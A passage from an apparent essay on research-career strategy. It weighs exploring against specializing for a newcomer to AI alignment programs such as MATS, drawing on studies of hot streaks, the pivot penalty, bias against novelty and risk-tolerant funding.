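The mentoring studies compare people by how far they moved from one mentor's topics. Other researchers have studied the order in which people explore and focus, which is closer to Lena's choice. One of their best-known results is that in art, film and science, people's most successful periods tend to begin when they stop exploring and start to focus. This seems to favor exploring first, but the people in these studies explored for years, and success may have led them to focus instead of the other way around.

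### Exploration before a hot streak

*Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) studied the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which someone produces several high-impact works close together. The researchers measured impact by auction prices for artworks, IMDB ratings for films, and citations within ten years for scientific papers. Their model assumes that the impact of a person's works varies around a typical level for most of a career and around a higher level during a streak. They fitted the model to each career to find when the streak began and ended. An earlier study, *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), found no sign that people produce more works during a streak, so the difference is in the impact of each work.

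To measure exploration, Liu and colleagues sorted each person's output into styles or topics. They used image-recognition software for the artworks, and plot descriptions and casts for the films. For scientists, they linked papers that shared references and treated each cluster as a topic. Then they calculated the entropy of the mix, which rises as people divide their work more evenly among more topics:

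H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's works on topic i, and n is the number of works. H is 0 if all the works are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different topic. A scientist who divides eight papers evenly between two topics scores 1/3.

The chemist John Fenn is one of their examples. He worked on many topics before his hot streak and scored 0.55. During the streak he concentrated on electrospray ionization, which gives large molecules an electric charge so that instruments can weigh them, and his score fell to 0.25. His work on electrospray ionization won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

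To see whether Fenn was typical, Liu and colleagues compared real careers with versions in which the streak started at a random date. In all three groups, people's work was more varied than expected before the real streak and more focused than expected during it. After the streak, their work was about as varied as chance would predict.

They also looked at stretches of a career (two years for artists and scientists) in which someone's work was more or less varied than their own average. When a varied stretch was followed by a focused one, the chance that a hot streak began was 20.5% above the baseline for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. The chance was below the baseline when someone explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first.

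These are relative increases. If a scientist's baseline chance of starting a streak were 10%, a 19.2% increase would raise it to about 12%. Liu and colleagues call the overall effect modest.

### Whether success came first

The paper describes its evidence as correlational. Northwestern Engineering's article about the study, *What Was Really the Secret Behind Van Gogh’s Success?*, makes a stronger claim, that hot streaks "directly result from" years of exploration followed by years of focus.

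People may focus because they have already found something good. Suppose a chemist tries five topics and gets a surprisingly strong result on one. She will probably drop the other four, and funders and collaborators will encourage her to. Her hot streak will then start at about the same time as her focus. Another chemist who tries five topics and finds nothing has no reason to focus, so researchers who explore without then focusing will have fewer hot streaks. Exploration helped the first chemist find her topic, but the second wouldn't get a hot streak just by following the same schedule.

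The study also found that scientists explored in smaller teams than usual and focused in larger ones, as we'd expect if a promising result attracts collaborators. But the topic they eventually focused on was less likely to be the most recent or most cited of those they had explored. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that people just follow their latest success. Citations take years to arrive, though, and scientists may know a result is good long before anyone cites it.

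The study also measures exploration by how varied the topics of a scientist's published papers are, which doesn't match sampling in a short program. If Lena spent a week on AI control and published nothing, that week would not count. But she would count as exploring if she finished her study of probes and then published another on AI control, even though she had committed to one problem each time.

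The researchers also studied much longer periods than a twelve-week program. According to Northwestern Engineering, they examined the four years before and after a streak began, and the average streak lasted about five years. Twelve weeks is about 6% of four years.

### What it costs to choose too early

University courses are more like sampling, because students can try a subject without producing anything new in it. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) compared graduates from England and Scotland, mainly those who graduated in 1980. While still at school, English students applied to study one subject at university. Most Scottish students took several subjects in their first two years and made their final choice roughly two years later than the English. Both groups spent about the same number of years in education and then entered much the same labor market.

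In Malamud's model, each course gives students some skill in a subject and some information about how well it suits them. Students who specialize early gain more skill in their subject but know less about the alternatives. If they take a job in an unrelated field after graduating, they lose the use of much of that skill. If skill matters most, English graduates should switch fields less often than Scottish ones, because they have more to lose. If fit matters enough, they should switch more often, because more of them will discover that they chose badly.

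About 42% of Scottish graduates took a job unrelated to their degree, and Malamud's preferred estimate puts the English rate about six percentage points higher. Undecided students might choose a Scottish university because it lets them specialize later, so for this estimate he predicted where students would study from where they had lived before university. He also compared England with Wales, where students specialize equally early, and found no difference.

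This is better causal evidence than the hot-streak study, because when students specialized depended mostly on where they grew up. It suggests that trying several subjects helped people find work that suited them, and that this benefit outweighed the skill they gave up.

But the English graduates who chose badly lost little in wages in the long run. Malamud's companion paper on wages, *Breadth vs. Depth* (2010), found that graduates who switched fields earned about 7% less in their first year but had caught up within six years. Average wages did not differ significantly between English and Scottish graduates at either point. A newcomer who picks the wrong agenda may also recover within a few years, provided they can move to another one.

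Lena is further along than these students were when they chose a subject. Scottish graduates who went on to graduate study were no less likely than English ones to change subjects. Malamud suggests that graduate study may reward specific skills more than jobs do, and an alignment program probably resembles graduate study in this respect. Lena's options are also closer together than physics and history. But when Malamud looked at engineers and counted a move from mechanical to electrical engineering as a switch, Scottish graduates still generally switched less, so fit can apparently matter even between neighboring specialties.

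### Good careers and exceptional ones

Some studies find that breadth helps and others that focus does, partly because they measure different kinds of success. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers in areas such as sport, science, music and chess, and compared the world's best with people just below that level. When they were young, the best had typically practiced other disciplines more and their own less, and they had improved more slowly at first.

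World-class athletes spent an average of nine years in two other sports during childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had more experience of other fields than scientists who won only national awards, and in a German sample they took longer to become professors. The differences in early breadth were moderate in sport, science and music, between 0.39 and 0.58 standard deviations.

Güllich and colleagues report the opposite pattern among young people and performers below the elite. Those who practiced more in their main discipline and did well early usually performed better later. Athletes who reached an international junior championship were 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach a senior one. Still, most senior international athletes had not reached a junior championship, because more than 99% of young athletes never do.

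A program that wants to train many competent researchers could favor early focus, while one hoping for a rare breakthrough might favor breadth. But comparing only people who are already very good can make breadth look more useful than it is. Suppose 1,000 people specialize early, 1,000 others start broad, and 200 in each group have exceptional talent. In both groups, a tenth of the exceptionally talented reach the elite, and half of those become world-class. Among the rest, 5% of early specializers and 1% of broad starters reach the elite, but none becomes world-class. Each group then produces 10 world-class researchers, but they are 10 of the 28 elite researchers who started broad and 10 of the 60 who specialized early.

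In this example, half of the world-class performers (10 of 20) started broad, compared with about a quarter of the elite performers below them (18 of 68). Starting broad seems to help people reach the very top, even though it didn't improve anyone's chances. Güllich and colleagues reject two statistical explanations, a limited range of performance among the elite and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme, but both differ from the selection effect in this example.

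They suggest three ways in which early breadth might really help. People may find a discipline that suits them better, become more adaptable learners, or avoid burnout and getting stuck in something they no longer enjoy. The first resembles Malamud's explanation. Their review counts the hot-streak study among its evidence, so the two aren't independent confirmation.

Scientists who range widely throughout their careers show a similar trade-off. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 49 million publications by 3 million scientists and measured how quickly the number of fields a scientist has worked in (F) grows with their number of papers (N), using the relationship F ~ N^β. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so his number of fields grew by about 65% each time his number of papers doubled.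 The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23, or about 17% more fields per doubling.

Lin and colleagues then looked at 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. At every stage of their careers, the quarter who ranged most widely were more likely than the narrowest quarter to write highly disruptive papers. A paper is disruptive in this sense if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. Late in their careers, the wide-ranging scientists were about as likely to write such papers as the narrow ones had been early in theirs. However, the wide-ranging scientists published substantially fewer papers per year throughout.

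Lin and colleagues think generalists have an advantage because entering new fields keeps them from relying too much on what they learned in training. The advantage doesn't seem to come from combining many fields in one paper. Papers that cited work from more fields were less likely to be disruptive, and teams of generalists did better than teams of specialists at any given number of fields. If Lin and colleagues are right, Lena would gain more from working in a second agenda for a while than from putting ideas from six agendas into one paper.

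But generalists also write more papers alone, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which small teams did more disruptive work, so team size may explain part of the difference. Generalists may also be different kinds of people to begin with. *Death of Renaissance Scientists*, a set of slides by Wu, one of Lin's coauthors, reports that 77% of scientists in one dataset and 84% in another kept the same research style. Three weeks of sampling probably won't turn a natural specialist into a generalist. Lin and colleagues found that scientists resemble their advisors in how widely they range, so people may learn some of this style, but they may also choose advisors who already work the way they do.

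### One topic now, another later

Some of the conflict between studies disappears if we separate short periods from whole careers. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) reviews several studies that do this. In one, the most cited computer scientists had worked in diverse fields over their careers but in only one or two at any given time. In another, biomedical researchers received more citations when they concentrated on a few topics within a three-year period, and when they changed topics between periods. A third found that scientists who often switched topics received fewer citations, but that the most productive scientists rarely switched early and often switched later.

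Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, also favor a balance between exploring new topics and continuing with familiar ones. They analyzed 31.8 million papers and found that few scientists achieve this balance.

Changing topic after a long period of focus can also work well. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) looks at about 5,000 academics who started a new research agenda after getting tenure, a permanent post. The papers they wrote on the old agenda before tenure were the most likely to become hits. After tenure, papers on the new agenda did better than papers on the old one. The comparison leaves out anyone who tried to start a new agenda and failed, so it makes changing look safer than it is.

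Alnor's own study helps explain why people can broaden later without losing much. It distinguishes specialization, the share of someone's work on a topic, from experience, the amount of work they have done on it. A postdoc whose five papers are all about heart transplants is more specialized than a professor with 25 papers on transplants and 25 on other things, but the professor has five times the experience. Across nearly a million biomedical papers, a team's experience with a topic predicted high citations much better than its specialization did.

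A researcher who changes topics after several years keeps their experience, but Lena has hardly any yet.

The studies also differ in what they count as exploring and how long it lasted.

| Study | What counted as exploring | How long it lasted | What success meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Producing more varied work than usual | Years | The start of a run of high-impact works |
| Malamud | Taking courses in several subjects | About two years | Finding work related to one's degree; wages |
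| Güllich and colleagues | Practicing or working in other disciplines | Nine years on average for athletes | Being world-class instead of just below |
| Lin and colleagues | Publishing in new fields | A career of 40 years or more | Writing highly disruptive papers |

None of them tested a few weeks of sampling. This could still help Lena rule out a bad fit, as in the toy model, and Malamud's results give some reason to think fit matters. But the studies of working scientists instead support finishing one project, changing agenda for the next, and treating the first few years of her career as exploration. The extension phase and second fellowships give some people room to do this. If she learns in her first program that she dislikes the work, she should change sooner.

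### How quickly the field changes

Specialists also do better in some fields than in others. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used the opening of Soviet mathematics to test whether the pace of a field explains the difference. The Soviet government had kept its mathematicians from publishing abroad or working with foreigners. When the Soviet system collapsed, a large body of their work suddenly became available elsewhere, especially in subfields where they had been strong, such as integral equations. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a colleague told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

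Teodoridis and colleagues tracked 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. They defined specialists as those who had published in only one of 33 subfields before the Soviet Union collapsed, and generalists as the 10% who had spread their papers most widely. Mathematicians who had split their papers evenly between two subfields just qualified as generalists, and some generalists had spread theirs much further.

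After the Soviet collapse, specialists' citation-weighted output in the less affected subfields fell by 22% relative to that of generalists. In the most affected subfields, the estimates imply that specialists' relative output rose by about 43%. Specialists there also gained collaborators, while generalists lost them. The same pattern appeared in Japan, where there is no record of Soviet mathematicians immigrating, so competition with immigrants for jobs doesn't explain it.

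Teodoridis and colleagues think specialists can absorb new results in their own field quickly, while generalists struggle to keep up with several fields at once. When a field moves slowly, its specialists gradually run out of new ways to combine what they know, and people with ideas from elsewhere have an advantage.

The mathematics study only partly supports early specialization in alignment. Alignment changes quickly as new AI models and methods appear, which favors specialists. But its foundations are also unsettled, whereas the Soviet results added to mathematics without overturning what Western mathematicians had already proved. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists may lose their advantage when a discovery challenges the foundations of their field, because their skills may no longer apply.

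The best balance between exploring and specializing probably differs between agendas. AI control has a fairly definite aim, and each new model gives researchers something to test. It looks most like the fast-moving subfields of mathematics, so a participant there has good reason to specialize early. Agent foundations researchers learn less from each new model and are still looking for the right concepts. People who bring ideas from other fields, perhaps from an earlier degree, may do better there.

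Interpretability changes quickly, and its researchers disagree about its goal. When Neel Nanda's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models, many of its skills remained useful for other safety problems. So Lena could specialize in methods that would still be useful after a similar change, such as testing a probe against simpler alternatives, and take longer to commit to a view of what interpretability is for.

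Lena also isn't yet a specialist or a generalist in the sense these studies use. Every mathematician in the Soviet comparison had published at least four papers before the collapse. Lena would be a beginner in several agendas after three weeks of sampling, and would still be close to a beginner in probes after twelve weeks of working on them.

The careers of MATS alumni are still too short for a comparison like the hot-streak study. The first participants started about five years ago, roughly the length of one average hot streak. Their careers will eventually be long enough, but most newcomers leave a program with too few papers for the study's measure of exploration, which can only be 0 or 1 for someone with two papers.

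## What tradition-breaking research costs and who gains from it

A newcomer chooses one project at a time, and decades-long careers are a poor guide to that choice. Researchers who compare individual papers have found that unusual ones are more likely to become very influential. They have also found that scientists who move to a subject that is new to them usually have less influence there, which seems to conflict with the first finding.

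The conflict mostly disappears if we separate two kinds of novelty. *Tradition-breaking research* departs from the topics, links or methods already established in a field. A *pivot* is a researcher's move away from the topics of their own earlier work. Lena's mentor might use his long experience with probes to show that everyone has been testing them on the wrong thing, which would break with tradition without being much of a pivot. A chemist who joins MATS and repeats a standard AI control experiment has made a large pivot, but the research follows the field's tradition.

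### The gamble on a new link

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often biomedical researchers try something new. They used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database that lists the chemicals each paper deals with. They linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same paper, and by 2008 the resulting network contained about 181,000 chemicals. An algorithm then grouped chemicals that often appear together into clusters, which roughly match scientific subfields.

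Each link in a new paper belongs to one of five strategies:

- **Jump:** the paper introduces a chemical that is not yet in the network.
- **New consolidation:** it links two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time.
- **New bridge:** it links two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time.
- **Repeat consolidation:** it returns to a known link within a cluster.
- **Repeat bridge:** it returns to a known link between clusters.

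Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated earlier ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although the ratio of untried links to known ones grew from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists increasingly concentrated on what they already knew. Many of the untried links were surely worthless, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

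The rarer strategies brought more citations, but their results were less predictable. In the three years after publication, papers that only repeated known links received an average of 8.38 citations, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical.

Whether the extra citations are worth the risk depends on how often such projects fail. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should try a new link only if it leads to a paper at least 76% as often as a safe project does (8.38/11.00). For a jump, the figure is 65%. If safe projects succeed 80% of the time, for example, new links have to succeed at least 61% of the time and jumps 52%. Foster and colleagues think the real success rates are below these thresholds, which would make safe projects the better choice, but this is an assumption because they only had data on published papers.

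A risky project also doesn't have to fail completely, and participants lose less when they can salvage more from a failed idea. A chemist who looks for a new link and doesn't find it may still have enough data for a paper on known ones. Lena's planned paper collapsed in week five, but she still had a poster by week twelve.

If citations don't make up for the risk, scientists must have another reason to take it. Foster and colleagues looked at papers that winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had published up to 30 years before each award. The winners had used jumps and new consolidations more often than other scientists. The researchers' explanation is that people occasionally gamble for extraordinary recognition.

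We can't tell from the prizes whether the gamble is a good one. Suppose five of 1,000 chemists who gamble win prizes, and so do five of 9,000 who play safe. Half of the winners gambled, even though 995 of the 1,000 gamblers won nothing. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers take more risks, see further ahead or are just luckier.

The winners of the most elite prizes stood out for new chemicals and for new links *within* a cluster. This kind of originality requires knowing a subfield well enough to see what its members have missed. Lena's nearest equivalent might be to ask whether a probe can detect a model that misleads people using only true statements. That question challenges an assumption of her mentor's agenda, but she could work on it with the skills and data she already has.

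### Recognition that comes late

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied about 660,000 papers published in 2001, in all fields. They searched each paper's references for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair added more to a paper's novelty score if the two journals had little in common. About 89% of papers had no new pair. They called a paper "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% for its field.

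One highly novel paper showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, works by blocking an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off. The paper cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 possible pairs of those journals were new, including one that joined a journal on gene expression to one on clinical psychiatry. Other scientists later studied the drug as a possible cancer treatment.

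Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds than comparable papers of reaching the most-cited 10%, and 15% higher odds of landing in the least-cited 10%. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.6%. These figures may slightly overstate the benefits of novelty, because Wang and colleagues counted a new pairing of journals only if a later paper cited the same two together within three years, which excludes combinations that nobody took up. However, they also tested other versions of the measure.

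The advantage took time to appear. When Wang and colleagues counted citations for less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1%, but they were ahead from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers needed nine years to show a clear advantage. Most of the recognition also came from other fields, where highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited. They had no significant advantage in their own field.

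MATS decides on extensions after about twelve weeks. Alignment researchers share drafts quickly, so they may recognize unusual work sooner than scientists did in 2001, but probably not within twelve weeks. Even the one-year follow-up suggested earlier for a randomized comparison could be too early to judge the most original projects, in which case it would make the safer schedule look better than it was.

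Programs can avoid part of this problem because their reviewers read the work instead of counting citations. But Wang and colleagues mention an experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel research proposals. MATS reviews research plans blind, but that doesn't prevent a bias against unfamiliar ideas.

Reviewers could instead give two scores, one for how likely the project is to work and one for how much the field would learn if it did. A program could then fund some plans that score low on likelihood but high on learning. It could also send each plan to one reviewer who works on a different agenda, since people outside a field are often the first to find a use for its unusual results.

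### The pivot penalty

The evidence on pivots is less encouraging. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, analyzed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal, and did the same for everything its author had published in the previous three years. They then calculated:

pivot size = 1 − (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

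A and B are the two lists of journal counts. The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same mix of journals as the author's earlier work, and 1 if the two have no journals in common. If an author used to cite two journals equally often, and now cites one of them and a third journal equally often, the pivot size is 0.5. For papers with several authors, the researchers averaged the authors' pivot sizes.

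A paper counted as a hit if it was among the most-cited 5% for its field and year. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Weaker scientists might pivot more, so the study also compared papers by the same person. This reduced the gap from 5.2 percentage points to 3.9, so differences between people explain only about a quarter of it.

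Papers with large pivots were even rarer among the most-cited 0.1%, so large pivots didn't raise the chance of an exceptional result. This is the clearest difference from the studies of novelty, in which unusual papers had a better chance of one.

Large pivots also made publication less likely. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted before a journal accepts them. Within five years, journals had published nearly all of those with the smallest pivots but only about two thirds of those with the largest. Foster and colleagues had no comparable failure rate for chemistry. If risky projects there also succeeded two thirds as often as safe ones, a jump would roughly break even and a new link would lose. But a pivot is not the same as a jump, and many projects fail before anyone writes a preprint.

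Covid-19 gave scientists an unusually good reason to change subjects. The median pivot size was 0.82 for papers on Covid-19 in 2020 and 0.60 for other papers. These papers had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often their journals had published hits in the past. Covid-19 papers appeared in better journals on average, but the penalty for a large pivot was still steep. The 45% of Covid-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse than papers on other subjects by scientists who had stayed fairly close to their earlier work.

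Scientists chose whether to study Covid-19, so Hill and colleagues also looked for researchers who had to change direction. A retraction gives researchers who were building on the retracted paper a reason to do so. Those who had cited a retracted paper more than once increased their average pivot size by 0.037 relative to a comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

This is good evidence that such researchers suffered, but not that the pivot caused all the harm. If it had, a complete change of subject would lower the hit rate by about 19 points, yet only 5% of papers are hits. A retraction can also ruin unfinished projects and cast doubt on related work, which would reduce a researcher's impact even if they didn't change subject.

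Unfamiliar readers explain only a small part of the penalty, since it was only about a quarter smaller when the same author published in the same journal and so had the same audience. Hill and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of specialized knowledge. Papers with large pivots often combined ideas in unusual ways but made little use of the standard combinations that most influential papers rely on.

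The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research, commissioned one evaluation of the earlier version. As Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, the evaluator praised the data but thought the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changing preferences among journals might explain the result, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

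The *Nature* version addresses some of these criticisms. The penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, so late recognition probably doesn't explain it. It also remains when the measure uses fields instead of journals. The criticism about benefits is harder to answer. A scientist might learn something from a poorly cited paper that improves the next five, and the study doesn't count that as a benefit of the pivot.

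Hill and colleagues say more research is needed on whether someone should give up after a failed pivot or stay and build expertise. They measure pivots against only the previous three years of a researcher's work, so a second paper in the new area already counts as a smaller pivot. The penalty is therefore best understood as a penalty for entering a new area. Their results don't show that it persists for people who stay there.

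### Newcomers and career changers

Lena has no papers, so she has no pivot size. The study includes only researchers with at least five works, and it can't measure pivot size for a first paper because there is no earlier work to compare it with.

Hill and colleagues found that, among papers from 2010, the penalty was at least as large for authors one to three years into their careers as for authors with ten years or more. The difference between the groups could be chance. The early-career authors had also each published five papers in the previous three years, which makes them very unlike most people who start a program such as MATS.

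Moving between alignment agendas might barely count as a pivot, because a paper on probes and a paper on AI control would probably cite many of the same machine learning conferences. The measure also works less well in parts of computer science, where databases list each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so an author can seem to change subject just by citing recent work. The larger areas of computer science showed a penalty but three smaller ones did not, and Hill and colleagues suspect the listing problem is one reason.

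So the pivot penalty is weak evidence against sampling for someone like Lena. If the penalty comes from missing expertise, she will face the same difficulty in whichever agenda she starts with, because she is new to all of them. If she left probes after two weeks, she would lose two weeks of learning, which the toy model already includes, but she has no established specialty to lose.

The study is much more relevant to people who enter alignment from another field. Its database divides science into 22 broad fields, and a scientist who switches to a new one is about 40% less likely to write a hit. The autumn MATS fellow who had published in mathematics and automated planning could expect a similar drop in interpretability. The drop might be smaller in agent foundations, where the mathematics would still be useful. For such people, the choice of agenda affects how much of their earlier training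 they can use.

But this isn't a reason for a career changer to stay out of alignment. Hits are defined relative to a field, so the figures don't measure whether one field matters more than another. A move that lowers someone's chance of a hit by 40% is still worthwhile if a hit in alignment would do more than about 1.7 times as much good as one in their old field. Many people who apply to these programs believe the ratio is far higher.

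Working with experts only partly offset the penalty in the study. Larger teams and teams with new coauthors had more impact overall, but papers with large pivots still did worse than papers with small ones in every kind of team. Supporters of early specialization can use this result to argue that if a career changer has to spend time learning a new field's ordinary knowledge, twelve weeks with one mentor is a better start than three weeks with each of four.

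### What is good for the field

Unusual work can benefit a field even when it leaves the person who does it worse off, because other researchers can use a discovery or avoid a dead end.

Some of the team behind the chemical network tested this in a companion paper, *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (2015), led by Andrey Rzhetsky, by simulating thousands of ways scientists could choose what to study next. The cautious strategy that scientists follow was efficient when the network was young, and it suits people who need steady output. Once the network had matured, riskier strategies uncovered the network much faster. Publishing failed experiments also helped, because other scientists then knew not to repeat them.

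It isn't clear which stage alignment has reached. The field is young, so this result suggests that the cautious strategy might serve it well for now. But the simulation measures how quickly scientists fill in a map whose basic units they already know. Chemists agree on what a chemical is, while alignment researchers still disagree about how to state the problem, so the simulation is a better guide to work within an agenda than to frame-finding.

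In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher described a related problem, which he called the division of cognitive labor. If every scientist works on the approach that looks best, nobody works on the second best, though the community would be safer with some people on each. He argued that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants credit has a reason to choose an approach that fewer people are working on.

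A simple example with invented numbers shows how far ambition might go. Suppose 100 newcomers can each join either an established agenda or a new one, and the two agendas succeed or fail independently. If n people join the established agenda, it succeeds with probability 60% × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). The new one follows the same formula with 20% instead of 60%. In both, each extra person helps a little less than the one before. If an agenda succeeds, the people working on it share the credit equally.

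| People on the new agenda | Chance that at least one agenda succeeds | Expected credit for each person on the established agenda | Expected credit for each person on the new agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 0.60% | – |
| 16 | 63.8% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 33 | 64.9% | 0.87% | 0.49% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 1.11% | 0.37% |

If everyone joins the established agenda, which has the better prospects, the field has a 59.6% chance of success. But the first person to switch to the new agenda would expect 1.0% of the credit instead of 0.60%, and others would gain by following until 16 people have moved. The field would do best with about 33 people on the new agenda, but each of them would then expect a little over half as much credit as someone on the established one, so few would go there for their own benefit.

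The field gains only about one more percentage point when the number rises from 16 to 33. If newcomers shared credit in this way, there would be little need to push them. The bigger danger is that their rewards work differently. An employer who hires someone after a fellowship looks at what they produced in those months, not at their share of a success that may come in ten years. An established agenda can supply publishable projects to 100 people almost as easily as to 80. Nobody then has a reason to leave it, and the field loses the first four percentage points as well as the last one.

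AI tools may increase the difference between what helps scientists' careers and what helps science. FQxI's *Risky Business*, a 2026 article on caution in research, describes a study in which James Evans (one of Foster's coauthors) and others analyzed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and their careers advanced faster. But the tools favored well-established fields over new ideas. More productive scientists may have been the first to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused all of the difference. Even so, these figures give newcomers another reason to choose a problem that AI already handles well.

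All this supports having some newcomers take unusual risks, but it doesn't show that Lena should be one of them or that everyone should spend three weeks sampling. Each person can specialize while the field as a whole explores, as in a MATS cohort. Sampling might even narrow the field if most people who compare agendas choose the one with the fastest results.

### Who could carry the risk

If the field wants more risky work than newcomers would choose for themselves, somebody has to reduce the downsides for them. Funders are best placed to do this, since they can support many projects and need only a few to succeed.

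*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding life scientists in the US. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people rather than particular projects and gives them time to fail. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants in the study had short review cycles and predefined deliverables, and were hard to renew after a failure. HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar records, and also moved into new lines of research.

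HHMI chooses its scientists carefully and may notice promise that doesn't appear in their publication records. The comparison adjusts for past achievements and changes over time, but it can't rule this out. The scientists were also already accomplished and had shown that they could use freedom well. When a newcomer fails, a program that tolerates failure can't easily tell whether a good idea didn't work out or the work was poor.

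Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe nobody will punish them for failing in the short term. A mentor can help with that, because they watch the work every week. They can make a risky project less frightening by telling participants at the start that a careful negative result can earn an endorsement. MATS would have to say the same about its own review, since the mentor's endorsement is only part of the decision.

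Programs could also promise some extensions in advance. Suppose a program with 120 fellows guaranteed twelve of them a six-month extension before they began, if they worked on an unusually ambitious question. At the usual rate of 75%, nine would have received one anyway, so the guarantee would add three extensions to a total of about 90. If the risky projects would have reduced their chances to 50%, it would add six. The extra cost is small because most fellows already receive extensions.

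But guarantees attract people who are good at making an ordinary project sound daring, and they remove a reason to work hard in the main program. The program could give the guarantee only to people who have already shown some research ability, such as by finishing a project in an earlier fellowship. That would exclude Lena the first time she applied, which might not be a great loss, since she still needs to learn how to carry out a project.

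Foster and colleagues make similar suggestions for science as a whole. They would separate job security from output early in a career, as Bell Labs did, and have agencies fund risky projects more aggressively. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Evans also proposes rewarding groups instead of individuals. A stream could try this by having four fellows share one paper. Three could work on questions likely to produce a result, while the fourth tries something that probably won't work. They could rotate roles so that nobody leaves with only a failure.

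MATS spreads risk across its mentors' research agendas. If it supported 20 agendas and each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. But each fellow would have a 90% chance of working on one that failed. This spread protects MATS and the field, but it protects fellows only if failure on a risky agenda doesn't count against them afterward.

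The 88% figure also depends on the agendas failing for different reasons. Twenty projects that all assume advanced AI will resemble today's language models could fail together. To spread the risk, a program would have to identify each agenda's assumptions and look for mentors who reject the most common ones. But a program can only choose among agendas that somebody already leads, and Refine's attempt to create new agendas with newcomers didn't produce a radically different one.

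The way a program such as MATS combines its advisors' ratings also affects which agendas it supports. Suppose four advisors rate an agenda nine out of ten and four rate it two. Its average is 5.5, lower than that of an agenda everyone rates six. A program that ranked mentors by average rating alone would tend to drop the agendas that divide experts, including some of the bets a portfolio is supposed to contain.

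The Gates Foundation has set up review panels in some of its research programs so that reviewers can champion unusual proposals as well as criticize them. It also uses short initial applications and funds projects on a trial basis. MATS could do something similar by letting each advisor choose one mentor whom the others can't veto, and giving that mentor one or two fellows at first. It should tell applicants which streams these are, so that those who join them knowingly accept the risk.

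An established researcher with a secure job can risk being wrong about an agenda for several years, but a fellow who needs a reference by April can't. Mentors can reduce the fellow's risk further by keeping the most speculative part of the work and giving the fellow a piece that will be useful even if the agenda fails. For example, if probes turn out to be useless for detecting lies, researchers in AI control could still use Lena's collection of misleading conversations to test their monitors.
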